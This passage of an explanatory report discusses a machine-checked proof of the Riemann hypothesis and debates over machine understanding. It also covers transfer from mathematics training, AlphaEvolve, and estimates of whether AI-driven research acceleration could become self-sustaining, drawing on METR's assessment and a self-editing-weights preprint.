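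These studies examine only sums that a child can do. Tracing how a model works through a long proof would be far harder, so they give little direct evidence about systems that prove theorems. But they do refute the idea that a network trained to predict text can only repeat what it has read.

### Three questions about one proof

When a mathematician publishes a convincing proof, readers usually learn that the theorem is true and that the author understands why. With some effort, they also come to understand why themselves. From the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, readers can learn that the hypothesis is true without learning whether the machine understands why or understanding it themselves.

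Checking that the theorem is true no longer requires anybody to understand the argument. Maynard's remaining doubt on the first day was about the formal statement, which is short enough for people to read. Without such a check, bad proofs are much harder to spot. Terence Tao said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly and emphasising the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". He thinks making models write in a formally verified language would in principle solve most of this problem.

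It is harder to establish whether Claude understands why the theorem is true. It wrote the code for the shortened versions, which takes some ability to see what the later steps require, though people directed the work. Its prose explanations were much less impressive.

A sharper test would use the Davenport–Heilbronn function, which resembles the zeta function in many ways but has zeros off the critical line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must fail at some step when applied to this function. A system that understood the proof should be able to identify that step and explain why it fails.

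Tao and Timothy Gowers both described weaknesses in earlier models to Mint in 2026. Tao compared a model's way of working to a stream of consciousness, whereas people like to outline a plan first. The comparison may fit a model's writing better than its computation, since Anthropic's 2025 study also found that Claude chose a rhyme before writing the line that led to it. Gowers thought that models struggled to apply what they had learned from one problem to the next, and lacked the aesthetic sense that leads people to neater proofs. The autumn's results, which came after he spoke, weaken the first complaint more than the second. Claude used ideas from many papers in a new argument, but the argument was enormous, and shortening it was a separate project.

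Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris who often uses language models in his research, has similarly mixed views. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, he credits them with useful ideas, counterexamples and proofs. But he finds that they spend paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in a passing phrase, and he has seen little sign that they can build a theory or decide which results should organise a paper. He worries most about passages where an extra hypothesis slips in unnoticed, a fault similar to the one *Objects Without Morphisms* measured. He wrote the post that autumn, before the Riemann proof, and it reflects one person's experience.

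People do not yet fully understand the Riemann proof. Kevin Buzzard is relaxed about incomplete understanding. He pointed out to Live Science that some papers have twenty authors who each understand only their own part, and "that's fine". But his example differs from the Riemann proof because somebody understands each part and can answer questions about it.

Andrew Ng, a doctoral student at the University of Bonn (not the well-known AI researcher), considers human understanding the whole purpose of mathematics. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026) agrees with Thurston that the idea underlying a proof is what matters, and that producing formally correct arguments is not a mathematician's real function. Idrissi takes a milder view. He would be glad if an AI settled a question about his own subject that had bothered him for years, but he would regard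 the work as unfinished if he could not see what made the answer true. Still, he thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable by itself, however ugly the proof.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests making machine proofs understandable by making them shorter. He would judge a proof by its length when it can use a shared library of definitions and theorems. Letovsky is an AI researcher, not a mathematician, and his idea comes from work on understanding computer programs. Replacing a repeated pattern with a named concept shortens the proof and leaves the reader with less to keep in mind. The norm has a similar effect in the proof about sums of squares.

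The Riemann proof partly supports Letovsky. Shortening it must have made it easier to read, but the version meant for reading is about four times as long as the most compact one, so the shortest proof is not always the clearest. Letovsky allows that there may be other criteria.

David Bessis, who left mathematical research to found a machine-learning company, thinks the emphasis on proofs was misplaced all along. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he describes one of his own best theorems, which took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts that would make it easy to express. Mathematicians gave the credit to theorems anyway, because hard theorems were easy to recognise and usually meant that somebody had done the other work too. Idrissi reports a related point by Tao, that solving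 problems, building theories and training people used to support one another, so success at one could be taken as a sign of success at the others. A machine that proves theorems without doing the rest breaks that connection.

If Bessis is right, proving even a famous theorem is weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person, as is writing a good definition, for the same reason. A concept that a machine invented and people then found they needed would be more direct evidence. In his newsletter essay *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, the mathematician Michael Harris passes on a challenge of this kind from his colleague Jean-Michel Kantor, who asks whether a computer could pose the Poincaré conjecture. Poincaré reached the question after years of trying to classify shapes and making mistakes about them. Alpöge and Claude, by contrast, started from a question Riemann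 had asked in 1859.

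## Whether self-teaching in mathematics speeds up AI progress

Szegedy thought that building a superhuman mathematician was the best route to machines that reason well about everything. A related claim is that the skill a model gains by practicing mathematics could carry over to other work, including AI research, and that better AI research would make the next round of practice more effective.

Some of the gain can be lost at each link in this chain. If each of the last three links passes on half of the gain, an eighth reaches the next round of practice. The first link is the best supported, since practice at least makes models more reliable at mathematics, but the other three need their own evidence.

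### From mathematics to other subjects

One way to test the second link is to train a model only on mathematics and test it on something else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained both copies on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning against an answer key and the other by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model.

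| Test | Before training | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

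The copy that practised improved on every test, but only barely on following instructions. The copy that imitated solutions became nearly as good at mathematics but worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 released models and found the same pattern. For most of the models that were good at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects, and those trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained by imitation.

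The likely reason is that practice changes a model less. Huan and colleagues compared the probabilities each copy gave to tokens before and after training. Practice mostly changed the probabilities of words that connect steps of an argument, such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

The amount of transfer is harder to estimate. The planning score rose by more than 50 points in both copies, which suggests that the original model had trouble giving its answers in the required form. On the science, programming and medical questions, practice added 9.5 points on average, compared with 26.1 points in mathematics. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on other reasoning tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics, and get about 80%. Without the planning test, they would get about 15%.

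Even the 9.5 points may include gains that have little to do with mathematics, because Qwen models sometimes improve when rewards are random. Training a third copy on random rewards would have helped separate the two effects. But there is other evidence of transfer. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Pang and others in which a first stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved a model in other fields.

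### Why correlated scores don't show transfer

Min and colleagues also cite a finding by Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, which they take to suggest that mathematics, programming and other reasoning depend on a shared ability. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in programming.

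This doesn't show that training in mathematics improves programming. Suppose a company releases a model every year, and each new model trains on more mathematics and more code than the last. If scores in both subjects rise every year, the models rank in the same order on both, and the correlation is 1. It would still be 1 if the mathematics training had done nothing for the programming. Epoch AI warns that differences in release date and training compute push its correlations up, since models several years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

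*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, also from Epoch AI, illustrates this by imagining two worlds. In one, a single deep ability underlies success at everything, while in the other, companies have to work on each skill separately and happen to work on many at once. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. The essay finds slight evidence for the second world in Anthropic's older Claude models, which were among the best at programming but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude's later proofs don't settle the matter, because Anthropic may have worked on mathematics in the meantime.

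### AlphaEvolve

A system can also help to build AI without any transfer between school subjects, if the problem it solves is part of the building. The best-documented early example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It searches for better computer programs as follows:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any attempt.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
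3. A Gemini model suggests changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the new program, adds it to the database if it is promising, and returns to step 2.

Gemini's weights stay the same throughout, so AlphaEvolve stores what it learns in the database. DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One of these problems is to find how many spheres can touch another sphere of the same size at once. The answer is 6 for circles on a flat surface and 12 for spheres in ordinary space. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous best.

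AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply certain matrices, which are tables of numbers, with fewer multiplications. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices. The obvious way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices with 49 multiplications (7 × 7). AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

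AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Google's own models through a more mundane improvement, a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made an important routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so eliminating it entirely would have saved no more than that. A separate improvement to scheduling in Google's data centres recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

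Through AlphaEvolve, Gemini helped make its own training cheaper. But AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate, and one cycle of improvement took months.

### How strong the loop has to be

Suppose an improvement of size 1 leads to a further improvement of size r, that one leads to another of size r², and so on. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

if r is below 1. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

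| r | Total after 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 3.36 | 4.94 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 2.10 | 6.11 | 57.3 | no limit |

With r at 0.3, the feedback increases the original improvement by less than half before fading. With r at 0.8, it multiplies the improvement by five before fading, which would matter a great deal in practice. The first two rounds look much the same at 0.8 and 1.1, but at 1.1 the improvement never levels off.

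Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out a similar quantity, modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ · a / σ

Here a is how much one unit of extra AI capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and the other steps of development, and σ is how much harder research becomes with each unit of progress. As an invented example, suppose a is 20%, χ is one half and σ is 15%. Then R is about 0.67, and the effect of any improvement fades. If the company becomes better at using what its AI produces and χ rises to 0.9, R becomes 1.2, although the AI is no more capable.

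This formula doesn't include the speed of progress. A company may progress much faster after doubling its spending, even if R stays below 1. When R is above 1, progress may at first look normal. Burtsev concludes that a steep rise in benchmark scores is not by itself evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

The length of each round also matters. In Burtsev's model, a small extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R per development cycle, however fast the rest of the research goes. If R is 1.1 and each cycle takes six months, the gain grows by at most 21% a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly notes that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds keep getting shorter. If the first round takes six months, the second three, the third one and a half, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If every round takes at least a week, at most about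 52 fit.

### An estimate of r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop for AI development as a whole. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Their figures lead to the following rough calculation:

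- A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
- Each point on the index has raised research productivity by about 9%, so 0.065 points raise it by about 0.6%.
- Research effort and efficiency have grown at about the same rate, so 0.6% more research effort should eventually raise efficiency by about another 0.6%.

So r is about 0.6. By the formula above, feedback this strong would eventually make an improvement about 2.5 times as large. For r to reach 1, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

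The 9% is the weakest part of the calculation. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and the 9% per point comes from spreading that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. But the 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. In a July note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

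### What holds the loop back

Testing an idea about how to train a model usually means training one, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If an AI system produces ten times as many ideas but the company has the same number of chips, most of them will have to wait. Some ideas also work only at a large scale, so better algorithms may not help much until the company can afford a larger training run.

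Experiments also take time. Lean can check a short proof in seconds, but nobody knows whether a new training method works until the training has run long enough. Running many experiments at once helps only when they don't depend on each other's results.

Some research goals also lack a verifier. AlphaEvolve needs a program that scores every attempt. Such a program is easy to write when the goal is a faster routine, but much harder when the goal is to predict which research direction will prove useful in two years. Systems that set their own mathematics problems face a smaller version of this difficulty, and often stop improving after a few rounds. The *Technical primer* that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026 reports that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

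Progress on one part of the work can also turn the rest into a bottleneck. Suppose training has two steps that each take 50 days. If AI makes the first step ten times as fast, the total falls from 100 days to 55, but it can't fall below 50 until somebody speeds up the second. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then slows. They also think that in the near term AI is more likely to speed up only in fields where results are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, than in every field.

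Self-teaching could ease the shortage of training data. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI systems could help design future practice tasks, which is close to what problem-setting systems in mathematics already do. Companies can also buy more chips with the money that better models earn, although so far investors have paid for most of the companies' spending.

### What the companies and their inspectors reported

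OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. In a survey, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that its researchers find the agents very useful.

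The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the finding that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, an estimate it called uncertain, and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the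 most important stages of training entirely on its own.

The finding is important, but the estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Readers can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said it did to avoid helping other developers.

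Including unreleased models changes the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in 2026 and otherwise no change in pace. He regards the report as strong evidence that AI may soon improve itself without people. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

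Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. The staff may have overestimated their productivity gain. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Or the staff may have been roughly right about their own tasks, while slower parts of the process, such as experiments, limited the company as a whole.

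The estimate of r is also sensitive to how many index points the twelvefold gain is spread over. If it were spread over 16 points, as in the earlier calculation, each point would add about 17%, which is above the threshold. If the internal model were 25 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each point would add only about 10%, well below the threshold.

The pace of progress could double even if r is below 1. If r were 0.5, feedback would eventually double the pace and then stop adding to it. If r were 1.1, the pace would also double early on, but it would keep rising. One year of data is not enough to distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on whether the pace keeps rising over several more generations of models.

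### How much of this comes from mathematics

None of these reports isolates the effect of practice in mathematics. The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly write code, run experiments and look after training runs, and they may have learned this from practice on programming tasks. Mathematics plausibly helped too, since Huan and colleagues' model improved at programming after practising only mathematics. But its programming score rose by 11 points from a low start, and nobody has shown that a model that already practises programming would make a similar gain.

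Mathematics has probably contributed more as a place to develop training methods. Mathematical answers are easy to check, so researchers can find out quickly whether a new method works. Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in a paper about mathematics, and the DeepSeek team then used it to train R1 on programming and science questions as well. This gain didn't depend on a model transferring mathematical skill to other fields.

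In a preprint from November 2026, a model came close to running the whole loop inside mathematics. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes how Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and others gave a 27-billion-parameter model graded answers to practice problems and let it edit its own weights directly. The model could test itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing the edit. It submitted three edits in eight reported sessions, and the best raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

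Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about r, which depends on whether an improved model finds the next improvement more easily. The three smaller models tested either made no edit or damaged themselves, and nobody had yet independently repeated the work. Wen (2026) surveys many such systems in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and finds that some can keep useful changes and a few have become better at producing the next change. None has yet shown improvement that reliably accelerates.

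An experiment could directly measure how much practice in mathematics contributes to AI progress. A company would train two models identically, except that one would practice mathematics for part of its training while the other used the same amount of computing for more programming. Both would then attempt the same AI research tasks, to test whether mathematics carries over to AI research. Each would also help train a successor, to test whether any advantage survives into the next generation. The companies that could afford this experiment have published no such comparison.
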